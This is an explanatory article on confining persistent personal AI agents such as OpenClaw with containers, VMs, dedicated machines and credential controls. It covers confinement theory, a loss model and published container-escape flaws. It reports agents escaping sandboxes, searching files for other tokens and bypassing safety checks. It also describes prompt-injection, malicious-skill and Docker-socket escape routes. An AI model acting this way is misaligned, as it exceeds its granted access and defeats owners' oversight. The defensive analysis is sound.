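# Isolating persistent personal AI agents with containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

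## What persistent personal agents are and how they are confined

A persistent personal agent is an AI agent that runs continuously for one person or household, keeps a memory between conversations, works to schedules and acts through its owner's accounts. It is built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Other software runs the model in a loop. This software gives the model a message or document, the model chooses a tool such as a shell command or a web browser, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model for the next step. Unlike a chatbot session, which ends when the user closes the window, a persistent agent keeps running and may start work at six in the morning because a scheduled task is due or an email has arrived.

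An agent that can read mail and run commands can also do damage with both, so owners have reason to confine it. The usual means are a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer, each of which puts a boundary between the agent and the owner's other files and programs. But the agent also needs passwords, keys and tokens for the services it works with. Granted credentials are those the owner deliberately hands over, and they work as well from inside the boundary as from outside. The hard question about confining such an agent is how much isolation helps when the agent holds these credentials.

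### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw, an open-source program that appeared in November 2025, is the best-known personal agent. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports that it started as a hobby project and that its use grew very quickly. The program also changes quickly, so findings about early versions need checking against later ones. For example, InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a major update that changed memory, add-ons, automations and security.

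An installation centres on the gateway, a single process that runs all the time on one computer. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a page of the project's documentation, the gateway connects to every messaging service the owner has linked, such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal or iMessage, and the operating system restarts it if it stops. Owners talk to the agent in chat apps they already use. When a message arrives, the gateway routes it to the right conversation, sends the text to the model and runs the tools the model calls for. Phones and other computers can join as "nodes", which accept commands from the gateway, including commands to use the camera, record the screen or report the device's location.

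The agent can run shell commands with the rights of its user account, control a browser, read and write files, send email and manage a calendar. Owners extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Many skills come from a public registry called ClawHub.

The model usually runs on a different machine from the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, prompts go to a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the chat platforms keep messages on their own servers. An owner who runs a model at home keeps the prompts there, but the chat messages still go out. A personal agent of this design therefore needs a network connection to work and cannot be fully isolated by disconnecting it.

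A persistent agent stores a lot of data on its machine. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed an early version of OpenClaw on a Linux virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies. They found login data for Telegram and WhatsApp, keys and tokens for the model providers, text files with the agent's persona and its notes about the user, full transcripts of conversations and tool runs, and a list of scheduled tasks. Nearly everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Later versions keep much of this in databases, and some file locations have changed, but the folder is still sensitive. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells owners to assume that anything in it may contain secrets or private data. Transcripts are easy to overlook, but they can contain a password that somebody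 once pasted into a chat.

Two parts of this stored state influence the agent's later behaviour. OpenClaw inserts the main memory and persona files into the model's context, by default up to 20,000 characters from each file and 60,000 in total. The gateway also runs scheduled jobs from a database, so they are not lost in a restart, as OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains.

The machine may also hold ambient credentials, which nobody meant the agent to have, such as the owner's saved browser logins, a cloud key in a configuration file or a token left over from an old project. IMDA points out that the agent by default inherits the privileges of the account that installed it, and can open any file that account can open. OpenClaw lets users replace keys in its settings with references to a secret store. Its developers warn in the documentation on secrets that this does not provide isolation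 by itself, because the agent can still use its file or shell tools to read a plain-text copy that remains on disk.

### One trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets a rule of one trust boundary per gateway, which means a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate hosts. A gateway does little to keep its users apart. By default, an agent that runs without a sandbox (any confined environment) can read the transcripts of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' conversations.

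Under this rule, conversation labels and approval prompts are not security boundaries. The label that identifies a conversation routes messages but does not authorise anything. Prompts that ask the operator to approve a command are guardrails for the operator's own intentions, and the developers recommend sandboxing and host isolation to anyone who wants a strong boundary. They also close reports without action if the reports show only that the model was manipulated, without a bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox. Their order of defence is to decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated".

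That position leaves most of the security work to the owner. If a family shares one gateway, every member who can message it has the same access to the linked accounts. The rule also governs who may give the agent orders, but does less to control whose words the agent reads. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message on. However, an agent with access to the owner's inbox can read a stranger's email there without a pairing code.

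### What each kind of boundary still shares

Methods of confining an agent differ mainly in what the agent still shares with everything else. Most of them run on a host, the computer and operating system underneath the container or virtual machine. The kernel is the core of that operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. Programs use system calls to get access to these, and a flaw in how the kernel handles a call can give a program more access than it should have.

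A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the host, enforced by the kernel. The processes see their own files and process list but make system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the machine. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, groups containers with lighter tools such as bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, because all of them depend on the host's kernel for isolation. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a system for running agents in small virtual machines, concludes that a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them.

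gVisor, a container system, narrows that dependence. It places a program called the Sentry between the contained software and the host, and the Sentry does the work of a kernel: it handles system calls, memory and signals itself. It does not pass the calls through. But the Sentry is an ordinary program too and has to make some calls of its own to the host, as gVisor's documentation acknowledges, so a path to the host's kernel remains, with less on it to attack. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the purpose as additional defence against the exploitation of kernel bugs. The price is some loss of speed.

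A virtual machine (VM) is a software-defined computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that runs VMs and divides the real hardware among them. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a VM controls that VM but must still get past the hypervisor. The VM shares with the host the hypervisor and the virtual devices, such as the simulated disk and network card, which are host-side programs that process requests from inside the VM. A microVM is a VM with very few of these devices. The usual example is Firecracker, which was built for cloud services that constantly start and stop programs. It boots in a few hundred milliseconds or less, fast enough to give every job a fresh machine.

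All of these run on the same physical processor as the host's other work. This makes side channels possible, in which information leaks unintentionally through timing, shared hardware, traffic patterns or physical emissions. It also makes covert channels possible, in which two cooperating programs pass information along a path not meant for communication. A dedicated machine is a separate physical computer used only for the agent, so it avoids the shared processor. However, it is normally on the same home network as the owner's laptop and often uses the same accounts. If both computers sync with the same cloud drive or browser profile, files and saved passwords can travel between them without a break-in.

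| Means of confinement | Kernel the agent runs on | What it still shares | What has to fail for the agent to get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The whole kernel | The host's kernel, the container software or its settings |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's, in front of the host's | A reduced set of calls to the host's kernel | gVisor, and then the host's defences behind it |
| Virtual machine | Its own | The hypervisor and a full set of virtual devices | The hypervisor or a virtual device |
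| MicroVM | Its own | The hypervisor and a few virtual devices | The same, with less code to attack |
| Dedicated machine | Its own, on its own hardware | The local network and any accounts in use on both machines | Another device on the network, or a shared account |
| Air gap | Its own, on its own hardware | The room, and whatever people carry in and out | The people and media that cross the gap, or the physical shielding |

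The first four rows also share the host's hardware, its network connection and any folder the owner has opened to the agent. The last row is the extreme case, an air gap, in which the computer has no network connection to other systems. A personal agent on such a computer has no access to chat channels, a remote model or online accounts. It could still run a local model over local files, but few people would consider that a personal assistant.

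Each step down the table, as far as the microVM, makes it harder to escape from a container or virtual machine and gain access to the host. Anthropic ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest of the isolation options it documents for its coding agent, Claude Code. IMDA cautions that "Dockers or VMs" alone may not isolate enough, because containers share the host's kernel and programs can escape from them. That reason applies to containers, including Docker's, but hardly to VMs. A better reason for doubt, which applies to every row except the last, is that any setup that lets traffic out can leak whatever the agent can read, as Anthropic notes of its own sandboxes.

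The rows also differ in which ambient credentials the agent can reach. A new VM or a second-hand computer has none of the owner's old cloud keys on it, provided the owner does not copy them over or sign in to all their accounts there. Granted credentials work the same wherever the agent runs. A mail server carries out a request with a valid token, and the request looks the same whether it came from a container, a microVM or a separate computer. Egress controls, which are rules that limit the outside addresses or services a confined program may contact, can block most of the internet, but not the mail server if the agent's job is to handle mail.

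### What goes inside the boundary

Confining an agent involves choosing both the kind of boundary and where to draw it. Two agents that "run in a sandbox" can differ a good deal in where that boundary lies.

In OpenClaw's own design, the gateway is the trusted part and stays outside any sandbox. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* assigns it the chat connections, settings, credentials and stored state. The owner can have the tools run elsewhere, such as in a container, but this sandboxing is off by default. Sandboxing the tools keeps shell commands away from the folder that holds the tokens. It does not stop the gateway from sending a message when a manipulated model generates the request, because sending messages is the gateway's job. An owner can instead put the entire installation in a VM or on a dedicated machine. That protects the owner's own computer much better, but it leaves the credentials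 in the same environment as the agent's shell. An owner can also combine the two approaches by running the gateway on a dedicated machine and the tools in a container on that machine.

How much of the agent Anthropic confines varies between its products and has changed over time. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, ran entirely inside a VM. The VM had access to the one folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. If the VM failed to start, however, the product was unusable. Anthropic's engineers then moved the agent's control loop to the host and kept only code execution in the VM. They judged that this had little effect on security because the VM still enforces the file and network limits on that code. They also moved local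 connectors, the add-on programs that link the agent to other software, to the host, where they run like any other program the user installs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers even less of the agent. It restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools and connectors run directly on the host.

An owner who shares a folder with an agent deliberately makes an exception to its isolation. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete, and a manipulated agent can do whatever the setting permits. Company security teams also found that the VM's isolation kept their monitoring software, which runs on the host, from seeing anything inside it.

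### How harm starts

The simplest way for an agent to cause harm is by making a mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a code project, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Neither case involved an attack. The deletions were requests to outside services with valid credentials, so the air gap is the only option in the table that would have blocked them.

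Prompt injection requires an attacker, but the attacker doesn't need access to the machine. The attacker gets the agent to follow instructions placed in text it reads during its normal work, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Some sources reach many agents at once. Microsoft's security researchers single out Moltbook, a platform where AI agents post and read messages, because agents that check it on a schedule may all read the same malicious post.

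A malicious add-on is a more direct attack, since it can bring its own code and does not have to fool the model. Microsoft describes installing an OpenClaw skill as basically installing privileged code. IMDA cites counts by the firm Koi Security, which found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and 824 by the middle of that month. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and carried a known program for stealing data from Macs. A separate machine helps here because it holds no family photos or saved bank logins, but the thief can still take the agent's own tokens. Microsoft's researchers describe a plausible attack in which a skill reads those tokens, the attacker uses them through the services' normal interfaces, and the activity looks much like the agent's legitimate work.

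The last way is for a model to treat a restriction as an obstacle and work around it to finish the task, with no attacker or misunderstanding involved. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a user's request. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, and another retried a failed deployment with an option that skips the safety check. Isolation helps here mainly by keeping ambient credentials off the machine, so that the agent cannot find them. More capable models will not obviously reduce the problem. Anthropic's engineers expect them to make fewer plain errors but to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

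### Why continuous running lengthens exposure

All four can happen to an agent that runs for only ten minutes, but with a persistent agent the problem can last longer, and it is less likely that someone is watching when it begins. An agent that checks mail and web pages around the clock takes in far more untrusted text than one that a person starts for a single task, and much of it arrives while the owner is asleep. The gateway also runs continuously, so it can be attacked at any time. IMDA reports that by late April 2026 a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, more than ten of them critical. A gateway that its owner never updates stays exposed to each of these for as long as it runs.

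Stored state is a greater risk in a persistent agent. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, it uses a gVisor container whose files last for one session, so a planted file disappears when the session ends. In a persistent agent, text that an attacker places in a memory file is loaded again each time the agent starts. Anthropic's engineers expect this danger to grow as agents keep more of their context. An attack can also be split across notes that arrive at different times. In a hypothetical example from IMDA, one note tells the agent to gather all relevant data in a single place when it prepares a financial report, and another tells it to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each note looks reasonable alone, and weeks may pass before the agent prepares a report and follows both.

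Restarting the agent fixes none of this, because its memory files and schedules are designed to survive a restart. IMDA therefore recommends rebuilding from a clean image, and adds that the clean-up may have to include databases and online services that the agent could change. Microsoft suggests backing up OpenClaw's workspace folder, which doesn't include the credentials. But by default the folder does contain the memory files, so an owner who restores a copy made after an injection also restores the attacker's text. OpenClaw's developers recommend keeping the folder in a private repository under version control, where an owner can at least search older versions for the day a strange instruction appeared.

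Wiping the agent's computer does not remove everything an attacker leaves behind. A copied token works until someone revokes it. If the attacker has used the agent's access to authorise another application on the owner's account, the service stores that permission, so it remains after the wipe.

### The advice of 2026

Microsoft published guidance on OpenClaw on 19 February 2026, about three months after the program appeared. Microsoft's researchers advise treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary personal and work computers. They say organisations that want to evaluate it should use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical device, and treat that environment as disposable. The agent should have dedicated, low-privilege accounts and tokens, and access only to non-sensitive data. The researchers also recommend regularly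 checking its saved instructions for rules that nobody remembers adding, reinstalling regularly, and rebuilding immediately at any sign of odd behaviour. For most environments, they say, the right decision may be not to deploy it.

Only one of Microsoft's five baseline measures concerns the kind of machine the agent runs on. The others deal with accounts, stored state and recovery, which fits an agent whose worst failures can happen in online services. The guidance is for company security teams, and much of its monitoring depends on Microsoft's own products, so a household can adopt the separate machine and accounts more easily than the monitoring.

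In its advice of 14 May 2026, IMDA similarly recommends running the agent on a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance. It also prefers several agents with narrow roles to one that can do everything, and recommends keeping the off switch, egress rules and logs where the agent cannot change them. It goes further than Microsoft on credentials, recommending that the agent not hold even dedicated ones. Instead, a credential proxy outside the boundary adds the real key to each approved request. OpenClaw's developers advise companies that share an agent to give it a dedicated machine, VM or container with its own user account and browser profile, and not to sign it in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager.

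This advice conflicts with the reason people install OpenClaw, which is to have it deal with their mail, calendar and files. An owner who follows Microsoft's advice to the letter gets an assistant that can see none of them. IMDA concedes that there is a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and asks only that owners choose the risk deliberately instead of accepting it through a default setting. As a compromise, the agent can have its own email address, to which the owner forwards what it needs, and access to one shared calendar. Anyone who steals its tokens then gets only the forwarded messages and that calendar, instead of the owner's whole mailbox.

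## What theory says a boundary can guarantee

Much of the theory behind today's advice on confining agents dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when many customers shared one large computer. Researchers asked how to run an untrusted program without letting it leak data, and what hardware a virtual machine needs. Each of their answers depends on stated conditions, and a personal agent does not meet all of them.

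### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. He assumed the system could keep the program out of files the customer had not given it access to. The program could still produce wrong results, which the customer could see, or pass the data to its supplier, which normally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent a program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. With a personal agent, the owner is the customer and a hijacker takes the supplier's place.

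Lampson listed ways a program could leak data to its supplier. It could store the data until the supplier's next call, write it to a file the supplier can open, or send a message. It could encode the data in the bill, because the supplier has to receive a copy. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time could detect the changes in speed. He called this last kind a covert channel.

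He counted covert channels as part of the problem because he wanted to confine any program, even a hostile one, and a program that can't write a file or send a message still affects the machine's speed. Information theory provides encodings that get a message through a noisy channel, so a program can use any effect on performance, however small, to leak data, although the data rate may be very low.

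Forbidding a program to call any other program would guarantee its confinement, provided it keeps no memory between calls. Lampson considered this quite impractical, since even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He therefore allowed calls to programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system has to be trusted and must block every channel through which information could leak, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He proposed that the customer decide what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and that the operating system enforce this, for example by slowing the program down. A customer who finds that too burdensome can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

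In a 1975 reply, Steven Lipner concluded that a system could close every channel except covert ones with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow it unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. To close them, the system would have to show each program a clock that depended only on that program's own activity, and it was unclear whether this was possible when users can also tell the time outside the system.

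A persistent personal agent violates Lampson's conditions by design, because it keeps a memory and its legitimate channels can carry far more information than a bill. Lampson thought a suitably restricted bill would leak only a few bits or tens of bits, whereas an email can carry a whole document. Under his rule, the owner would have to determine the contents of every email, which would leave the agent little to do. A hijacked agent that can freely send email doesn't need to signal through a covert channel such as the processor's load, so covert channels matter mainly when the owner has closed the agent's ordinary channels.

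### What a hypervisor has to get right

In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg proved a theorem about which computers can run virtual machines. They required three things of a hypervisor. Programs must behave as they would on the real machine, apart from timing and available memory. Most instructions must run directly on the processor, for speed. The hypervisor must keep complete control of the machine's resources.

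Their model is a processor with two modes. The operating system runs in supervisor mode, where every instruction is available, and ordinary programs run in user mode. A *privileged* instruction works in supervisor mode but traps in user mode, where the processor interrupts the program and hands control to a fixed routine. A *sensitive* instruction can change the mode or the program's memory allocation, or gives a result that depends on the mode or on where the program sits in real memory. If S is the set of sensitive instructions and P the set of privileged ones, a hypervisor can be built whenever S ⊆ P. The University of Notre Dame's *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a teaching post, states this as the principle that all sensitive operations must be privileged. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some machines that fail it can still run VMs by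 other means.

The proof constructs a hypervisor that runs in supervisor mode, while everything inside the VM, including its kernel, runs in user mode. Harmless instructions run directly on the processor. When the VM's kernel tries to execute a sensitive one, such as a change to its memory limits, the processor traps, passing control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor then determines what to allow and imitates the effect within the VM's share of the machine. The PDP-10, a computer of the time, failed the condition because its instruction for returning to user mode did not trap, so a hypervisor would not have gained control when a VM's kernel used it.

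The theorem shows that a correct hypervisor can exist on suitable hardware, not that any particular hypervisor is correct. A trap only hands control to the hypervisor. If the hypervisor then mistakenly gives two VMs the same memory, they are no longer isolated, even if the processor meets the theorem's condition. The formal model also leaves out input and output devices, so the theorem does not cover a modern VM's virtual disk and network card. Nor does it cover Lampson's covert channels, which depend on timing.

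For one hypervisor, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have proved part of what Popek and Goldberg assumed. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to the memory, processor state and devices of the VMs on AWS's Graviton5 servers, released in June 2026 (InfoQ). In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs. These establish that a VM's private state stays hidden, apart from permitted disclosures, and that operations on other VMs do not alter it. The proofs depend on the compiler and hardware being correct, and they do not yet cover managing PCI devices, which include disks and network cards.

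An owner who rents such a server gets a better-justified boundary than most, because tools for confining agents often rely on larger assumptions. *Sandlock* (2026), for example, describes a Linux sandbox for agents' code, but it assumes the host's kernel is trustworthy and leaves kernel flaws and side channels out of scope.

### Separate computers or separate virtual machines

*Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation* (Rutkowska, 2014) argues that using two separate computers does not necessarily give the best isolation available, as many people assume. Rutkowska led the development of Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a user's work among many VMs. Her main example was Tor, software that hides a user's internet address. Some people ran Tor on its own computer so that an attacker who took over the browser on their laptop could not easily reach it. But the two computers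 had to communicate, so the Tor computer exposed the code for its network drivers and protocols to both the laptop and the outside, and could be no more secure than that code.

VMs on one computer can exchange data through shared memory, with much simpler code at each end. Qubes also puts the Wi-Fi card in its own VM and can do the same with USB controllers, so an attacker who exploits a driver controls only that VM. VMs are also easy to create. Rutkowska kept her email program in one and her encryption keys in another, and could open suspicious attachments in a third that she discarded afterwards. She thought someone with one spare computer would very likely use it for several such tasks and lose much of the benefit. She acknowledged that her estimates of how hard each attack would be came from experience and intuition.

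The strongest case for separate hardware comes from her own later writing. In 2014 she considered attacks on a hypervisor very difficult and attacks on the processor's isolation features extremely difficult. She set out a new plan in Qubes OS's *Qubes Air* (2018), published that January. By then, researchers had found more flaws in Xen, the Qubes hypervisor, that affected Qubes than she could accept. They had also just published Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that use the design of modern processors to read data across boundaries. She now called the hypervisor a single point of failure, because a serious flaw in it exposes every VM on the machine, however carefully the user has divided work among them.

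She planned to let Qubes place some compartments on separate devices, such as a cheap single-board computer that holds only the encryption keys. The devices would keep the narrow interface Qubes already used for requests between VMs, which partly answers her 2014 objection.

Rutkowska considered leaks between VMs less serious when they require both sides to cooperate. Covert channels between two compromised VMs often carried only a few bits per second, sometimes tens, and she thought them mostly irrelevant to ordinary users. At ten bits per second, however, a 128-bit key can leak in 13 seconds. Side channels can expose a VM that nobody has compromised. She called them fatal in essentially any scenario, although hard to exploit on a desktop where the user decrypts a few messages a day. She also warned that using separate machines does not rule out side channels.

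For a personal agent, the choice between a dedicated machine and a VM depends largely on what the agent needs to exchange with the owner's laptop. A dedicated machine that needs only the internet can sit on a guest network and exchange nothing with the laptop, in which case most of Rutkowska's objection no longer applies. If the owner links the two machines with file sharing, remote control and a shared browser profile, a VM with one shared folder may well expose less.

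In another of Rutkowska's examples, the kind of boundary hardly matters. Twitter's website gave a logged-in user full control of the account, including the power to revoke other apps' access. She advised using an app with revocable access for daily reading and posting, and keeping the website login in a VM reserved for administration. She thought this was better than just giving Twitter its own VM, because daily use of the website would keep exposing the most powerful login to hostile links and pictures. The app did not need its own VM, because its login could do less damage.

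### The confused deputy

A program can also do damage with authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's 1988 paper, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

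This happened without anyone breaking through a boundary. According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved this, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. The staff added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

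Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

An agent that reads strangers' email and holds its owner's mail login is in much the same position as the compiler. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could repair the compiler because they knew which file name came from the user and which was their own. A model receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text and has no built-in way to tell them apart. The post therefore advises developers to plan for a worst case in which the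 attacker has direct access to the model's tools. One remedy it gives is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent could not send the owner's mail while it was reading a stranger's.

### Authority at a remote service

A boundary restricts what a program can reach on the host, but a remote service sets the permissions of the credentials the agent has been granted. If a token lets an agent in a container delete its owner's mail, it still does after the agent moves to a VM. Stronger isolation makes it less likely that someone who hijacks the agent will reach the host, but it doesn't limit what they can do to the mailbox.

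*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates confinement from authorisation. The system runs an agent in a microVM and sends its file operations and network requests through a monitor on the host. If the agent has no other way out, and the host and monitor work correctly, nothing leaves until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is wholly hostile. *KAIROS* does not guarantee that the monitor releases the right things, because that depends on what the owner wanted, which people can rarely specify fully in advance. The monitor can hold a file change in a temporary copy, but a request to an outside party generally cannot be undone once sent.

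Other proofs cover how information flows inside the agent's software. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built a program for running agents that labels every value and carries the labels through each step of a computation. They proved security theorems about it by machine. These theorems cover where data came from and where it may go, and they do not depend on a boundary around the agent's computer.

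Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) come close to testing ambient and granted credentials separately in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. In one test, they placed a secret in a file in the user's home folder and asked the agent, over a chat channel, to send it to them. This worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but failed on three similar agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In another test, all four agents followed an instruction to message a second account, whose user had not asked for the message. NemoClaw's network filter blocked a visit to an arbitrary web address but not the unwanted message, which went out over a chat service the agent was allowed to use.

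These agents differ in more than their sandboxes, so the comparison does not show the effect of isolation alone. The model also mattered. In repeat tests with GPT-5.5, OpenClaw did neither of these things, but IronClaw still sent the message.

### An example with numbers

A simple formula shows how much isolation can save:

Expected yearly loss = p × (R + q × H)

Here p is the chance that somebody hijacks the agent in a year, R is the loss the hijacker causes through the credentials granted to the agent, H is the loss on the host, and q is the chance that the hijacker escapes to the host. An agent that runs directly on the owner's computer has q = 1. For illustration, let p = 0.02, R = $10,000 and H = $20,000.

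| Chance of escape (q) | Loss through granted credentials | Loss on the host | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $400 | $600 |
| 0.1 | $200 | $40 | $240 |
| 0.01 | $200 | $4 | $204 |
| 0 | $200 | $0 | $200 |

The first barrier is well worth having because it saves $360 a year. One that is ten times stronger saves another $36, and a perfect one only $4 more. The remaining $200 is p × R, which does not depend on q. An owner who already has the barrier with q = 0.1 would therefore gain more by halving R, perhaps by giving the agent a separate mailbox, than by strengthening the barrier. Halving R would lower the expected loss to $140 a year, compared with $200 for perfect isolation with the original credentials.

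These results depend on how R compares with H. If the agent has only a throwaway account and R is $500, a perfect boundary removes nearly all of the expected loss, reducing it from $410 with no boundary to $10.

### Ambient credentials and the off switch

Isolation also keeps ambient credentials away from the agent and makes the agent easier to stop.

The formula already includes the first. Ambient credentials on the owner's laptop are part of H, because a hijacker has to reach the host to take them, and they may well make up much of the $360 that the first barrier saves. But the barrier protects them only if they stay outside the boundary. Suppose the owner signs in to their usual browser profile inside the VM, bringing in a saved login that could cost them $5,000. If we count that loss only once, it moves from H to R, and both become $15,000. With q = 0.1, the expected loss rises from $240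 to $330, even though the VM is as strong as before.

The expected loss can fall below $200 because an owner can pause a VM or unplug a dedicated machine even if the hijacked agent ignores an instruction to stop. If this prevents 30% of the loss through granted credentials, R falls to $7,000 and the expected loss with q = 0.1 falls to $180. Egress controls can also reduce R by stopping the agent from sending its tokens to an attacker's server.

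However, stopping the agent prevents only harm that has not happened by the time the owner notices. It cannot recall a sent email or disable a copied token. The owner can revoke the token, but that works just as well for an agent with no boundary.

The four quantities are also not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. An owner who feels safe behind a strong boundary may give the agent more accounts, which raises R, or check on it less often, which may raise both p and R. R and H can overlap if the owner's laptop is signed in to the same mailbox as the agent. q also varies between attackers. One who wants only the mailbox has no reason to try to escape, while a skilled attacker who wants the laptop may succeed more often than average.

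The formula leaves out honest mistakes by the agent, and it requires a price for private letters and for harm to other people, which an owner may not want to set. It also gives only an average. With these numbers, 49 years out of 50 cost nothing and the other costs at least $10,000.

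## Published escape flaws in containers and virtual machines

Nobody has measured the chance that a hijacked agent escapes to the host (q in the formula above). The closest public evidence is the flaws that researchers and vendors have disclosed. Most have an entry in the CVE catalogue, an international list that numbers each flaw, and many have a severity score from 0 to 10. An entry usually includes the class of flaw, what an attacker needs and which version fixes it, but much less information about how often anyone has used the flaw.

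*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between bad container settings, flaws in the software that runs containers, and flaws in the kernel. It cites surveys that document more than 200 weaknesses across these and other layers. It also notes that the largest AI providers typically use Firecracker or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers.

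### Settings that leave a container open

An agent can escape some containers without exploiting a flaw. A privileged container has nearly all the powers of the host's root user, the account with full control of a Linux system. If the owner shares a host folder as writable, the agent can change anything in it. An agent whose container has access to the Docker socket, a file programs use to send commands to Docker, can start another container with no effective restrictions.

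Docker is working as designed in each case, so there is no CVE entry or update to install, and the owner has to change the setting. Criminals have exploited exposed Docker control interfaces for years, often to mine cryptocurrency. Marchand and colleagues associate such mistakes with developer tools and quickly built agent prototypes, and many personal agents are such prototypes.

OpenClaw's optional sandbox runs the agent's tools in a Docker container. Until February 2026, it passed the container's settings to Docker without checking them, so unsafe settings could take effect without the owner noticing. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) compares the code before and after the repair. The old code would have allowed the settings to attach the Docker socket to the container, join the container to the host's network or turn off the kernel's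 extra restrictions on it. An attacker first had to influence the settings, perhaps through a malicious plugin, an altered configuration file or an agent session that could write to the configuration.

Version 2026.2.15 blocks the dangerous settings, according to MITRE's CVE record, *OpenClaw* (2026), which rates the flaw's severity at 7.7. The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the sandbox had relied entirely on Docker's defaults for isolation. The new code rejects a list of host folders, including system folders and the Docker socket. The list in their paper omits ordinary home folders, so an owner could still share the folder that holds OpenClaw's own tokens.

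A later OpenClaw flaw shows how hard it is to keep a list of forbidden settings complete. The agent has a tool for changing the gateway's settings, and the developers kept a list of those it must not change. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the list was not kept up to date as settings were added. A manipulated model with access to the tool could therefore change how commands ran or where the gateway forwarded credentials, and the changes survived a restart. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list with one of permitted settings, so the agent can now change only a few low-risk ones.

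A third weakness let an attacker run commands on the host without involving Docker or the kernel. An agent's tool call could specify which gateway to contact, and OpenClaw did not check the address. The call could send the gateway's login token to an attacker, who could then change the list of approved commands and run a command on the host. The developers have since restricted which addresses a call can use and removed remote access to the approval list.

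Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 OpenClaw advisories. Of these, 39 involve the container boundary, two of them critical, and 240 involve the gateway's connections and the messaging channels. Many of those 240 flaws let unauthorized people give the agent orders and so use its granted credentials without needing an escape flaw.

### Flaws in the software that starts containers

Docker and many other tools use a small program called runc to create containers. It normally runs as root on the host while it prepares the container, and it handles material from the container's image, the package of files the container starts from. A malicious image may be able to make runc misuse its root powers, which makes runc a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. Software that gives containers access to graphics processors (GPUs) has had the same problem.

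| Software and disclosure | Class of flaw | What the attacker needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, February 2019 | A container could overwrite the runc program on the host | Root inside the container, and a user or program on the host that started or entered it | runc runs from a protected copy of itself |
| runc, January 2024 | A reference to a host folder leaked into the container | A malicious image or build file, or control over where a command started | Version 1.1.12 |
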